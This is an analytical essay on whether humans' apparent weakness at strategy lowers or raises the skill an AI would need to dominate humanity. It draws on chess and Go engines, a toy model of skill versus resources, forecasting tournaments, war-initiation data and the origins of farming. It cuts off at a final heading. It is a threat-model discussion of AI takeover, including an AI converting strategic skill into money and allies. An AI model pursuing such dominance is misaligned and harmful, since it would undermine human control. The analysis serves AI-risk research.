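# Whether weak human strategy lowers or raises the bar for AI strategic dominance

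## How can weak human strategy both lower and raise the bar for AI?

Strategic dominance is a lasting position in which one party can settle important outcomes whatever the others do. Humans hold this position over the other large animals. For example, people's decisions determine whether gorillas keep their forests, and gorillas can do very little about it. Writers on AI risk have long asked whether an AI system, or a group of them, could gain the same position over humans.

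Human dominance of the planet looks like the natural precedent for AI dominance, but an argument that began with board games has led people to draw opposite conclusions from it. Humans seem to have become dominant without being especially good strategists. Some conclude that an AI only modestly better at strategy could dominate humans in turn. Others conclude that strategy was never what made humans dominant, so better strategy alone would gain an AI little.

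### From board games to the human example

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go. Both programs had drawn on human play. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, started from the rules and random moves and learned by playing against itself. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), it then won 100 games to zero against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee.

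Chess ratings show how steep the effect is. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, the journalist Timothy Lee gives the chess program Stockfish a rating of 3545 and the top human, Magnus Carlsen, 2839. Under the Elo system used for these ratings, a player who leads by d points has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw counted as half a win. Stockfish's 706-point lead gives it an expected score of about 98%, though this is rough because engines and people mostly play in separate pools. Both sides start with the same pieces, so Stockfish's advantage is entirely skill. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected computers to gain a similar advantage in tasks as different from chess as military conquest.

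Critics answer that the programs relied on a simulator, an exact model of the game's rules in which a program can try out moves without consequence and start again, and that the real world has no equivalent. Lee describes a chess program that he and two fellow students wrote in 2001. It listed every possible sequence of four moves, scored each resulting position by counting pieces, and worked backwards on the assumption that each side would pick its best move. It checkmated their professor. Modern engines search much further and judge positions far better, but they too need to know exactly what position each move will produce. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student in robotics at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that all the famous results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world".

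*AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, explains why dead ends make long plans hard to learn. If a program gets its reward only after H steps, and each step has a chance ε of leading to a dead end, it reaches the reward with probability (1 − ε)^H. With an illustrative ε of 1%, that probability is about 37% over a hundred steps and 0.004% over a thousand, so a program attempting a long plan almost never gets a reward to learn from. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but a government can't undo its decision to start a war.

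Games also have a clear score and fixed rules. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, counted a win as plus one, a draw as zero and a loss as minus one. Outside games, a simple score can go badly wrong. Microsoft gave its chatbot Tay the aim of engaging people on Twitter in 2016, but withdrew it within a day because racist insults proved an effective way to do that. The rules outside games are also harder to know in advance. Lee points out that armies discover their mistaken assumptions when the fighting starts, and companies learn what customers want by trying to sell it to them. An accurate simulator of war or business would itself take a lot of real-world data to build, he adds in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. More generally, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that people are limited by computation in chess but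 by knowledge in medical research, and he thinks most tasks are not like chess.

Part of this objection is out of date. In 2018 critics also stressed hidden information, and AI had not yet mastered StarCraft II, a video game in which players see only the ground near their own units. DeepMind's AlphaStar has since learned to play it better than almost all humans. Developers now train language models by trial and error too, so the method is no longer limited to games. Long sequences are still a problem. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, a 2026 episode about rebuilding AlphaGo, contrasts that program with language models, where a simple training method has to identify which of more than 100,000 tokens (fragments of text) earned the reward.

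Defenders of the analogy point out that early humans came to dominate other animals without a simulator of the savannah. Each new weapon and shift in climate changed the terms of the contest, and humans had no way to measure how they were doing over a thousand years. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes that introductions to AI risk often open with much the same argument, that humanity triumphed over other species because it was more intelligent, so something more intelligent still will triumph over humanity. The human example is a good reply to the claim that dominance requires a simulator, but a weaker reply to doubts about a particular AI, because a training method that fails without a simulator will still fail even if human brains can do without one.

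Critics also question how good humans are at strategy. "Humans are not very good at games," the researcher François Chollet told Quanta, warning against making too much of AI's victories. If the same is true of war and politics, humans seem to have taken over the planet despite being mediocre strategists.

If strategy put humans in control of every animal larger than a rat, then a mediocre strategist managed it without a simulator to practise in or a score to learn from. A somewhat better strategist might then take control from humans, which lowers the bar for AI. But human weakness at strategy could equally mean that humans won by some other advantage, which an AI might lack, and that raises the bar. Grace leans towards this second view, arguing that humans are powerful mainly because they share discoveries and accumulate them over generations. *Limits to Learning*, an essay on the same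 theme, goes further and puts the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans at "small to none". Both discuss intelligence in general, of which strategy is only a part. Neither treats the higher bar as a guarantee of safety. *Limits to Learning* expects no single AI to take over in one stroke, but it regards a group of AI agents running part of the economy as a serious threat.

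### What counts as better strategy

Strategic skill is the ability to choose and adjust plans that achieve distant goals against or among other agents. Resources are everything else that helps a party prevail, such as numbers, money, weapons, allies, legal authority and time. The return to skill is how much a given gain in skill raises the chance of prevailing, with resources held fixed. The bar is how far an AI's strategic skill must exceed that of the best human groups for the AI to dominate, given its starting resources.

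*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines a strategically superhuman agent as one that is "better than the best groups of humans" at real-world strategic action. The skills it lists are predicting people and organisations; persuading, delegating and building coalitions; and planning over years while adjusting to events. Among humans, the best chief executives, officers and statesmen have these skills. An AI could have them and still be hopeless at a Rubik's Cube, which it could pay somebody to solve. Comparing AI with groups seems the right standard, because general staffs, cabinets and large companies would stand in its way, and an AI that can outplan any one general may still be unable to outplan a general staff.

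The post's definition measures how an agent acts in a given situation, so an agent shut inside a perfect simulation has no strategic power, and an agent on a laptop with no money is not strategically superhuman however well it plans. That makes sense if the aim is to identify when humanity has lost. But the definition combines skill and resources into a single quantity, and the dispute about the human precedent is over which of the two explains it.

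The best human groups will also improve. Barak and Edelman argue that a planning AI should be compared with AI-assisted humans, meaning people and organisations that use AI tools and advice but make the decisions themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong post similarly argued that if AI keeps making human groups stronger, the standard an AI must meet keeps rising, and perhaps no AI ever meets it. The post's author accepted this as possible in principle but did not count on it, because an AI could also use most of what strengthens humans.

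The remaining factor is headroom, the distance between the best human strategy and the best possible one. Tic-tac-toe has none, because a careful child already plays it perfectly. Barak and Edelman suspect long-term strategy has little. They argue that politics and markets are chaotic, so beyond some horizon even a very sophisticated planner can predict no better than simple rules of thumb. One LessWrong reader restated this as the claim that humans are already close to optimal at long-term strategy, but allowed that this might be stronger than what Barak and Edelman meant.

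Sceptics of AI dominance can argue that humans already plan about as well as the world permits, or that humans plan badly and won by other means, such as culture or numbers. It is hard to argue both about the same kind of planning. Evidence that human strategy falls well short of what is possible would therefore weaken Barak and Edelman's argument, which is of the first kind, but encourage people who make the second.

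### Dominance over animals and dominance over people

Humans dominate other species, and some humans dominate others. These are separate facts, and they bear on AI in different ways.

Humans came to dominate other species without anyone planning it, through what many groups did for their own reasons over a very long time. Those groups had language, fire and spears as well as any advantage they had in planning. Because skill and resources grew together, we cannot tell from the outcome what skill would have done alone.

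Contests between people have the opposite defect. The parties have similar brains and can copy each other's methods, so they differ modestly in skill, but they can differ enormously in money, soldiers and office. Resources would decide most such contests even if greater skill brought a large advantage, because resources vary more. Grace fairly remarks that the big differences in power among people do not seem to be about intelligence, but this is evidence about a narrow range of ability. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay made the same objection to their figures on executives' test scores, arguing that small gains from intelligence within the human range would not prove that the gains stay small far above it.

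An AI contending with humans would fit neither pattern well. Its lead in skill might lie outside the human range, but it would start inside human society, with owners, laws and rivals who could imitate it. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, argues in an episode from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that even capable systems gain real-world power only through human and institutional choices. Gorillas had no such control over how much power humans gained.

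### One equation and two readings

A small model makes the disagreement exact. All its numbers are invented, and only the comparison between the results means anything.

Let p be a party's chance of prevailing. The log-odds of prevailing are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero for an even contest and positive for the favourite. Suppose that

log-odds of prevailing = a × s + r

where s is the party's lead in strategic skill, a is the return to skill, and r is a resource term, positive for the side with more resources and zero when the sides are equal. Elo's formula is the special case in which r is zero, because both players start with the same army. There a is about 0.0058 per rating point. Games are clean evidence about skill for exactly this reason, and for the same reason they are no evidence at all about resources.

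For humans and other animals, if the log-odds of human success are 6 (odds of about 400 to 1) and the skill gap is 2, the equation becomes 2a + r = 6. More than one pair of values for a and r satisfies it. In reading A, human success comes mostly from skill, with a = 2.5 and r = 1. In reading B, it comes mostly from resources, with a = 0.5 and r = 5. Both fit the human record exactly, but they give different predictions for an AI whose skill lead over the best human groups is 1, half the lead that humans have over animals in the model.

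| | Reading A (skill) | Reading B (resources) |
|---|---|---|
| Return to skill, a | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Humans' resource term over animals | 1 | 5 |
| Log-odds of human success | 6 | 6 |
| AI's chance with equal resources (r = 0) | 92% | 62% |
| AI's chance with fewer resources (r = −2) | 62% | 18% |
| Lead needed for a 95% chance, r = 0 | 1.2 | 5.9 |
| Lead needed for a 95% chance, r = −2 | 2.0 | 9.9 |

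The last two rows give the bar, if we treat a 95% chance of prevailing as dominance. If there were only 4 units of headroom between the best human strategy and the best possible one, an AI could clear the bar under Reading A with either level of resources, but under Reading B it could never do so by skill alone and would have to gather more resources first.

Human success alone is not enough to distinguish A from B. Whether the weakness of human strategy helps depends on what "weak" means. It may mean that humans fall far short of the best possible strategy. This is a claim about headroom, which is not in the equation for humans and animals. Headroom is how much an AI could improve on human strategy, but it doesn't measure how much that improvement would be worth.

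Or it may mean that humans were only slightly better at strategy than the animals they displaced, which does change the equation because it shrinks s. If the gap falls from 2 to 1, either the return to skill or the resource term has to rise to keep the total at 6. Someone who holds the resource term at 1 must raise the return to skill to 5, and an AI with a lead of 1 and equal resources then wins 99% of the time. Someone who holds the return to skill at 0.5 must raise the resource term to 5.5, and the AI's chance stays at 62%. So the same finding about humans can support alarm or calm, depending on which term a person decided in advance to hold fixed.

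Weak human skill therefore does not, by itself, show that the return to skill is low. In the discussion under *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, for example, chess players describe composed problems, hundreds of moves deep, that people can solve and engines cannot. Stockfish is far from perfect but still beats everyone, because the return to skill depends on how much a lead over the opponent is worth, not on perfect play.

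The model makes Reading B look stronger than it should in one respect, because it treats skill and resources as independent. Much of what counts as resources in the human case, including the spear, began as skill. An AI with time could likewise turn skill into money and allies, so r would not stay at −2. The model also assumes that the parameter a is constant over the whole range of skill, and nobody knows whether that is true.

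### Evidence that could separate the readings

To tell Reading A from Reading B, we need contests in which skill and resources don't move together, such as those where the better strategist had the smaller force. With a lead of 1 and a resource term of −2, the better strategist should win about six times in ten under Reading A and fewer than two in ten under Reading B. Famous conquests by small expeditions could serve as test cases, provided the historian counts disease, steel and local allies as resources rather than as part of the commander's skill.

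Barak and Edelman offer a thought experiment that would make a cleaner test. Two firms compete, one run entirely by AI and the other led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. If the firms have equal capital and the same access to customers, r is close to zero. If the AI's lead were 1, the AI firm should then come out ahead in about 28 of thirty such pairs under Reading A and 19 under Reading B, a difference that chance would rarely hide. But the lead has to be measured separately. Otherwise, a believer in A can explain a poor result by saying that the AI was not much better at strategy after all, and a believer in B can explain a good one by saying that it was vastly better.

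Forecasting could supply part of that measurement, because it is a component of strategy that researchers can score. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that events have already disproved, or soon will disprove, their predictions about AI's abilities in forecasting and persuasion. If AI systems forecast world events better than the best human teams, there is room to improve on those teams and the AI's lead is real, at least in forecasting. The return to skill would still be unknown until someone checked whether the better forecaster also wins. Persuasion is harder to place in the model because a party that persuades well soon gains allies, which makes its skill hard to separate from its resources.

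## How good are humans at strategy?

Both conclusions about AI start from the premise that humans are poor strategists. People usually support this premise with a list of failures, such as invasions that ended in retreat, experts who missed major events in their own field, and admired companies that went bankrupt. Such a list is easy to compile and is weak evidence by itself.

### Failing often and being unskilled

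Two perfect players in an even game without draws would each win half the time, and so would two terrible players. War is similar in that every war with a clear result has a loser, so even a world of brilliant strategists would produce plenty of lost wars. In the equation above, s is a party's lead over its opponent, so it can be zero whether both sides are close to the best possible strategy or far below it.

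A choice can also be good even if it usually fails. Suppose a state that goes to war loses 1 unit of value whatever the outcome, gains 4 if it wins, and neither gains nor loses by staying at peace. With a 30% chance of victory, its average gain from war is 0.3 × 4 − 1 = 0.2 units, so it should fight, even though it will lose the war seven times in ten.

Evidence of weak skill has to show that people could have done better. For example, they may have ignored information they had, or done worse than someone else with the same information. They may also improve as soon as someone trains them, puts them in teams or keeps score, which would mean they had been well short of their limit.

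For forecasts the distinction can be exact. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not, so a lower score is better. If some kind of event happens a fraction p of the time and a forecaster always gives it probability f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The p(1 − p) part remains even for someone who knows the true frequency, and the (f − p)² part comes from the forecaster's own error. If coups happened in 5% of cases and an expert always said 20%, the expected score would be 0.0475 + 0.0225 = 0.07, and about a third of it would be avoidable. We can't tell from the total alone how much was avoidable, so we need a better forecaster to compare with.

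### Forecasting political events

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), reported on almost twenty years of such comparisons. He recruited 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism and asked them about events inside and outside their fields. A Long Now Foundation summary of one of his talks (2007) puts the total at 28,000 forecasts, while the WNYC Studios radio segment *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000 predictions. The two figures probably describe the same work, because experts gave a probability for each of three possible outcomes per question.

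Tetlock scored the answers for calibration (whether events happened about 70% of the time when an expert gave them a 70% chance) and for discrimination (whether the expert gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't). According to a chapter summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, the average forecaster barely beat random guessing. Experts did better than undergraduates but about as well as educated professionals from other fields, and they overestimated the chances of rare events even more than those professionals did.

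The well-known comparison with a chimpanzee is weak evidence about skill, since the questions might have been close to unpredictable. The comparison with statistical models is much better evidence. The more informative models consistently beat the average forecaster by a wide margin, so more accurate forecasts were available. Accounts differ on cruder rules. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, says that even simple algorithms outperformed the experts, whereas CXO Advisory says that people beat or tied some of them. Collins also disputes the popular summary that experts are useless, because other people did worse.

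A poor forecasting score could still reflect poor incentives. Outside Tetlock's study, few experts lose their jobs over a bad forecast, and many have an audience to please. On the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* page, Tetlock describes how critics attack intelligence agencies for missing a threat and then for raising a false alarm, which gives analysts a reason to shift their forecasts away from their latest mistake. He proposed forecasting tournaments partly to reward only accuracy.

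The largest such tournament began in 2011, funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Five university-based teams competed to forecast world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments during the contest. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, describes how the project trained some volunteers in probability, had some work in teams, and put the most accurate 2% from the first year into elite teams. Each step improved both calibration and discrimination. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner estimate that a tutorial of about an hour improved accuracy by roughly 10% over the following year, and that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals. Most of the elite group, whom they call superforecasters, stayed near the top from one year to the next,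 which lucky guessers would not have done.

This is the clearest evidence of weak human skill in any part of strategy. If an hour's reading makes people noticeably better at predicting wars and elections, they were not close to the limit before. It also shows that humans can correct the weakness, at least when someone scores their forecasts. Kay (2016), in *Teams of foxes make the best forecasts, but expert hedgehogs can help*, observes that governments and businesses still prefer "hedgehogs", who explain everything by one big idea, to the more accurate "foxes", who know many small things. Kay thinks they may have good reason. A leader needs a story that others can act on as well as a set of probabilities, and a forecasting tournament doesn't test the story.

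### Starting wars

War comes closer to strategy as a whole, but there are far fewer cases. Lindley and Schildkraut, in *Is War Rational?*, examined 79 large wars between states from 1815 to 1991 to see how often the initiator, usually the side seeking to change the status quo, won. They averaged the outcomes recorded in two standard databases. The last column of the table below excludes draws and unclear results and gives the range between the databases.

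| Period | Wars | Initiator won | Initiator lost | Draw or unclear | Initiator's share of decided wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1900 | 32 | 73% | 20% | 6% | 78–79% |
| 1901–1991 | 47 | 43% | 37% | 20% | 49–58% |
| 1946–1991 (also in the row above) | 23 | 33% | 39% | 28% | 44–47% |

Lindley and Schildkraut treat a failure to win as a sign of miscalculation. They argue that states start wars intending to win, and that bad luck should not fall more often on the side that starts the war. They grant that a state might knowingly fight a losing war because its other options were worse, but they have found nobody who argues that this is now generally true. They conclude that miscalculation now dominates decisions to go to war.

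The last column gives some reason to doubt this. Since 1945, initiators have won a little under half of the wars that had a winner, roughly what we would expect if the two sides were evenly matched. Arguably they should do better, since they choose when to fight and whether to fight at all. But a target that expects a crushing defeat will often concede without fighting, so the wars that do occur are disproportionately ones that both sides thought they might win.

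The falling win rate since around 1900 is poor evidence of falling skill. Human brains did not get worse, so something else must have changed. In the introduction to *Why Nations Still Fight* (2025), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow suggests two changes in the conditions of war. Before the age of nationalism, a conqueror usually had to defeat only an army, but now it must also subdue a hostile population. Cheap weapons, such as the Taliban's roadside bombs and Ukraine's drones, also help the weaker side.

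The worsening odds for states that start wars could still be evidence that leaders are slow to learn. Lindley and Schildkraut find that states have kept starting wars at a roughly steady rate since 1920 even as those odds fell. That would be an avoidable error, because the results were public. However, there are many more states now than in 1920, so each one may be starting wars less often. The trend in the odds also depends on which wars one counts. Lindley and Schildkraut quote Wang and Ray's finding that initiators of great-power wars won 74% of the time in the nineteenth century and 67% in the twentieth. The two databases also disagree on who started 22 of the 79 wars, and one lists Poland as the initiator of the Second World War because its rule looks for the first militarised act.

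In *The Past and Future of War* (2010), Lebow described a list of just over ninety wars since 1648, out of about 150 between states. Each war on the list caused at least a thousand combat deaths and involved at least one dominant, great or rising power. In *Why Nations Fight*, a book published the same year, he found that states that started wars won only about half of them militarily and achieved their political goals in about a quarter.

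The second figure, a success rate of a quarter, is stronger evidence of weak strategy. The fact that every war has a loser does not explain it, because both sides can miss their political goals. Strategy is also supposed to connect the fighting to those goals. Military and political outcomes can differ. Egypt lost its 1973 war against Israel but later recovered the Sinai peninsula through the peace that followed, while the United States overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003 and then faced an insurgency that left it worse off. Still, a low success rate could partly reflect ambitious goals, and a state that achieves half of an ambitious goal may do better than one that achieves a modest goal in full.

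Lebow lists nine systemic wars, which drew in most of the great powers of their time, from Louis XIV's Dutch war to the Second World War. The initiators lost eight of them. He attributes six of these defeats to miscalculated escalation, in which the initiator expected a short war against an isolated opponent but other powers joined in. However, the list includes only wars that other powers joined, so it leaves out cases where the initiator kept its opponent isolated, as Prussia did against Austria in 1866. Eight defeats in nine therefore overstates how badly leaders judge the risk of escalation in general.

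The better evidence is about what leaders knew. In his newer data, Lebow finds miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of 88 uses of armed force since 1945, and he thinks leaders could have avoided many of these misjudgments with information available at the time. He describes leaders who plan only for the opening stage of a conflict and have no Plan B. He and his colleagues had earlier studied cases including the American decision to cross the 38th parallel in Korea in 1950 and Argentina's invasion of the Falklands in 1982. They found leaders who had committed to a risky course, sought out encouraging reports and stopped listening to warnings.

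If that is right, it meets the test for weak skill. But Lebow judged these cases knowing how they ended, and a warning looks wiser after a defeat. He also studied only decisions to use force. A leader who wrongly decides against a war that would have succeeded doesn't appear in his data, so we can't compare the error rates of leaders who fought and leaders who held back. Lebow himself says there is no benchmark for how much miscalculation is a lot.

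Some leaders may not even have been trying to act strategically. Lebow attributes 58% of the motives in his older data to standing, or rank among states, and argues that people who fight for honour accept risks that a calculating person would refuse. In 1914 the chief of the Austrian general staff wanted war with Serbia regardless of the consequences. That is a poor basis for policy, but it is a somewhat different failing from wanting to win and choosing a bad plan.

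### Is strategy possible at all?

A more radical view is that nobody could do much better. In *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, Betts (2000) defines strategy as "a plan for using military means to achieve political ends" and works through ten critiques of the idea that such plans can succeed. Some of the critiques are that war is so complex and so subject to chance that its political results are very hard to predict, and that a gamble looks like genius only after it has paid off. Others concern leaders who don't understand their own motives, military organisations that pursue their own routines, and political compromises that leave a plan split between different approaches.

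Betts answers each critique and concludes that strategy is possible but difficult. He calls the prospects of carrying out any particular strategy successfully "weak at best", then sets out conditions in which it can work. He favours simple plans, in which fewer things can go wrong.

The critiques differ greatly in how much room for improvement they imply. If war is too chaotic to steer, even the best possible strategist would do little better than a general does now. If the main problems are self-deception and bureaucratic habit, a strategist without those failings could do considerably better. Betts's essay gives reasons for both views, and we can't tell from the wars alone how much each explains. An AI that acted through a human army or ministry would also face some of the human problems, however clear its own thinking was.

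### Luck and skill in companies

Business offers many more contests to study than war, and companies' accounts record the results. Many companies stay ahead for long periods, as we would expect some to do if good strategy wins. However, *Random Walks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (Denrell, 2004) showed that chance alone can also create long-lasting leads when the effects of luck accumulate.

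If a fair coin decided each year which of two identical companies gained a point on the other, there would be about a 35% chance that one of them never fell behind in twenty years. A business writer could write a book crediting that company's bold chief executive and distinctive culture for a lead that came from chance.

Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed, in *How Long Must a Firm Be Great to Rule Out Chance?* (2012), estimated how many companies would look great through luck alone. They ranked American companies against each other for each year from 1965 to 2008 and estimated how likely a firm at any given rank was to move to any other. Profits persist from year to year, so a test that treated each year as independent would find too many great companies. They then calculated how often a firm would have to reach the top ranks before chance became an unlikely explanation, and found that more firms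 met that standard than luck would produce.

So lasting success in business isn't all luck, but the rest isn't necessarily strategic skill. Resources such as a patent, a monopoly or a well-placed port can keep a company on top for decades under mediocre management. Henderson and colleagues didn't set out to test whether the losing firms made avoidable errors, or how far the winners fell short of the best possible plan. Their work is good evidence that some firms have lasting advantages, but we can learn very little from it about how good people are at strategy.

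### When a bias helps

In *Strategic Instincts* (2020), the political scientist Dominic Johnson argues that some biases evolved because they helped people win contests, and that they still can. This challenges much of the case against human strategists, which rests on their biases. His main example is overconfidence, which makes people try for more, give up less easily and frighten off some rivals. Johnson credits George Washington's confidence with keeping the American Revolution going when a cooler assessment might have ended it. He also defends the habit of assuming that a rival has hostile intent when circumstances might explain the behaviour. In the 1930s, people with that habit were right about Hitler sooner than those who gave him the benefit of the doubt.

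The invented war above shows how this could work. If fighting uses up 1 unit and the prize is worth 4, a state with a 10% chance of victory should not fight, because it would lose 0.6 units on average. But suppose it can demand the prize first, and its rival gives way half the time and fights otherwise. The demand is then worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 1.7 units on average. An overconfident leader will make the demand, while a modest leader who thinks only about the fighting will not.

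However, a good strategist could make the same demand without the false belief, by noticing that the rival might back down. On this account, the bias is an easy substitute for skill, and it fails when conditions change. If the damage from fighting rises from 1 to 10, the same demand loses 2.8 units on average, and the overconfident leader may make it anyway. This may be why Johnson and Lebow can both be right: confidence may help in small contests where rivals back down and ruin states that start large modern wars. Johnson also replies that sincere confidence is hard to fake. But he chose his historical cases to illustrate the argument, so they show that a bias can help but not how often it does.

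Johnson's argument means that a badly calibrated belief is not automatically a strategic error, because it can help intimidate an opponent. A general planning an invasion can sometimes benefit this way, but Tetlock's experts had nobody to intimidate when they were forecasting other people's affairs.

### How low is the bar?

Gooen (2025), who builds forecasting and decision tools, argues in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* that human intellectuals set a very low bar for AI. He uses "intellectuals" broadly, to include executives, policy analysts and investors as well as authors. He thinks existing AI technology could already support systems that do some of their strategic work better.

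Gooen cites Tetlock as evidence that much expert commentary is unreliable, and argues that executives and popular commentators are selected mainly for skills other than strategy. He writes that most executives spend less than 20% of their time on high-level strategy and reached their positions by being good at a long list of other things, while popular commentators succeed mainly through marketing. The analysts he most trusts work from public information, so their advantage comes from care and method, which he thinks software could copy. He presents these points as a collection of thoughts, with hard data to follow later. The selection argument gives a plausible reason to expect executives to be weaker strategists than they could be, but no measure of how weak they are.

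Gooen thinks conventional wisdom is often decent. When leaders do make a serious mistake, he blames conflicts of interest or stubbornness more often than a lack of intelligence, and he says somebody has frequently recommended the right course already. He guesses that making a company's big-picture strategy 20% better might raise its profits by only 0.5%. He therefore rates human strategic skill as low but also sees a low return to improving it, at least for advice that other people have to accept. This is close to Reading B, though he is confident that AI will soon be the better strategist.

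His point about ignored advice also complicates the comparison. If someone in an organisation has the right answer but the organisation doesn't act on it, its best thinkers are better at strategy than its decisions suggest. The organisation could ignore an AI adviser too, but an AI that made the decisions itself wouldn't have this problem, and might gain more from avoiding office politics than from planning better.

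### Where humans are weak, and where nobody can tell

The evidence that humans are weak at strategy is strongest for forecasting. People who have not been trained or scored on their forecasts assign inaccurate probabilities to political events. Models do better, and a little instruction improves people's forecasts. The premise is therefore true of forecasting, although the best human teams forecast much better than the average expert.

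Decisions to use force probably come next. The win rates are mostly inconclusive, but leaders are probably bad at judging risk once they want a war and at planning beyond its opening. The evidence is the gap between military victory and political success, and the case studies of ignored warnings. The main reason for doubt is that hindsight may make these mistakes look more obvious than they were.

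Humans look better at responding to an existing threat. The same systemic wars that went badly for Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler were successes for the coalitions that formed against them. Those coalitions usually had more resources, so their victories don't prove superior skill, but someone had to assemble them, often from states that distrusted each other. Humans also seem to learn some strategic lessons over long periods. According to Lebow, the great powers were at war 95% of the time in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, 71% in the eighteenth and 29% between 1815 and 1914, and they have not fought each other directly on a large scale since 1945. He attributes much of this decline to learning, though he thinks the great powers are still slow to accept that force rarely raises their standing. Nuclear weapons surely contributed to the decline too.

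Most of the rest can't be measured at present, including the ability to choose and pursue a plan over decades, which matters most for dominance. A researcher would need nearly 200 comparable contests to tell a strategist who wins 60% of even contests from one who wins 50%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Tetlock had thousands of forecasts, but Lindley and Schildkraut had 79 wars across two centuries, and no general or statesman fights more than a handful. Gooen suggests writing down strategic advice now and having a trusted AI grade it in ten years. That would at least prevent people from rewriting their advice afterwards. But as Tetlock told the Long Now Foundation, "there are no control groups in history," so the grader would still have to work out what would have happened under a different plan.

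## Did humans come to dominate other species through skill or through numbers, institutions and time?

Humans dominate other species even though human generals and forecasters make many avoidable mistakes. Gaining that dominance may have taken very little skill. Bostrom (2014), in *Science AMA series*, a Reddit question-and-answer session, suggested that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He wrote that humans filled that niche because they got there first, not because they were best suited to it. People who think the bar for AI is low can cite this in support.

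### The inference from timing

The argument for Bostrom's claim is that the first species intelligent enough for civilisation should build one before evolution has time to make it much more intelligent. Evolution changes brains over hundreds of thousands of years, while people can go from villages to cities in a few thousand. *How minimal is our intelligence?*, a forum post about the origins of cities, discusses the essayist Gwern's version, which is that if people with a lower IQ could have built a civilisation, they would have done so earlier, and we would now face the same problems with less ability to solve them.

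Suppose a species' intelligence rises by g units every thousand years, and it begins a civilisation L thousand years after reaching the minimum intelligence needed for one. By then it exceeds the minimum by g × L units. Humans are close to the minimum if the delay was short or their intelligence evolved slowly.

The delay was very long by historical standards but short by evolutionary ones. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) reports that people who behaved in modern ways were living in Africa by 70,000 years ago, and that they reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, so these people and their descendants went without it for at least 58,000 years, or more than 2,000 generations. The human and chimpanzee lines separated at least six million years ago, and if intelligence had risen at an even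 pace since then, 58,000 years would account for about 1% of the rise. The delay is therefore compatible with Bostrom's claim, unless intelligence rose in bursts and one of them carried humans well past the minimum.

Farming began separately in at least six regions: south-west Asia, China, New Guinea, Mexico, the Andes and eastern North America. It began in all six within the last 12,000 years, although their populations had separated much earlier. The ancestors of New Guinea's farmers, for example, arrived there more than 40,000 years ago. If farming had required a new genetic improvement, that improvement would have had to arise independently in each region at around the same time. People probably had the ability to farm before they separated, and something else delayed it.

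Coincidence is a poor explanation for all six regions starting to farm in the last 12,000 years. If each had been equally likely to start at any time in the last 50,000 years, the chance of this would be (12/50)^6, or about 1 in 5,000. Knowledge building up at a similar pace everywhere could explain some of the clustering, but a worldwide change in conditions explains it more easily.

Richerson and Boyd, with Robert Bettinger, proposed in 2001 that farming began because the climate changed. The last glacial period was dry and low in the carbon dioxide that plants need, and its weather varied so sharply over short periods that a group that depended on a crop would soon have lost it. Once the climate settled, farming became possible and, they argued, in the long run compulsory. *How minimal is our intelligence?* also gives climate the main role, along with some local luck. The farmers of the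 Fertile Crescent could draw on wild plants from three land masses, and the long dry season favoured grains, which keep for years. Even then, good storage took a long time to develop. People were using crude stone-lined pits around 9500 BCE, and by 6000 BCE they had buildings that could hold 80 tons of wheat for four years or more.

If the climate explanation is right, farming began when it did because the climate changed, not because human minds changed, and the timing argument loses much of its support. But the climate explanation does not easily explain why, as far as anyone knows, nobody farmed during the previous warm period, from about 130,000 to 110,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* already existed.

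Perhaps people then were not yet intelligent enough. If so, they crossed the minimum between that warm period and the separation of the later farming populations, and Bostrom is about right. Or perhaps they lacked only the tools and knowledge that later people had built up. In that case, humans could have crossed the minimum much earlier, and we can't tell from the timing how far above it they are now. *How minimal is our intelligence?* offers a third explanation, that people could not leave the fish-rich lakes of Africa until about 80,000 years ago, when a gene let them make a fatty acid that brains need. This explanation looks weak because archaeologists have found early *Homo sapiens* from around 100,000 years ago in caves in Israel.

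The first scattered signs of modern behaviour at African sites date from 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, which would fit a sudden improvement in the brain at about that time. However, *The acheulean handaxe*, which questions whether early stone tools were cultural, notes that these signs vanished between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and later returned. That pattern is hard to reconcile with a lasting genetic change, but it could arise if one small group lost knowledge and another rediscovered it.

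Even if humans are close to the minimum intelligence needed to start a technological civilisation, this would show only that evolution stopped well short of the best possible mind. The timing of civilisation is not evidence of how much power a little more intelligence would bring. Starting a technological civilisation is also a different achievement from outwitting a rival. An early plant breeder, for example, needed patience and a good memory but had no opponent to outwit.

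### A genius in the Stone Age

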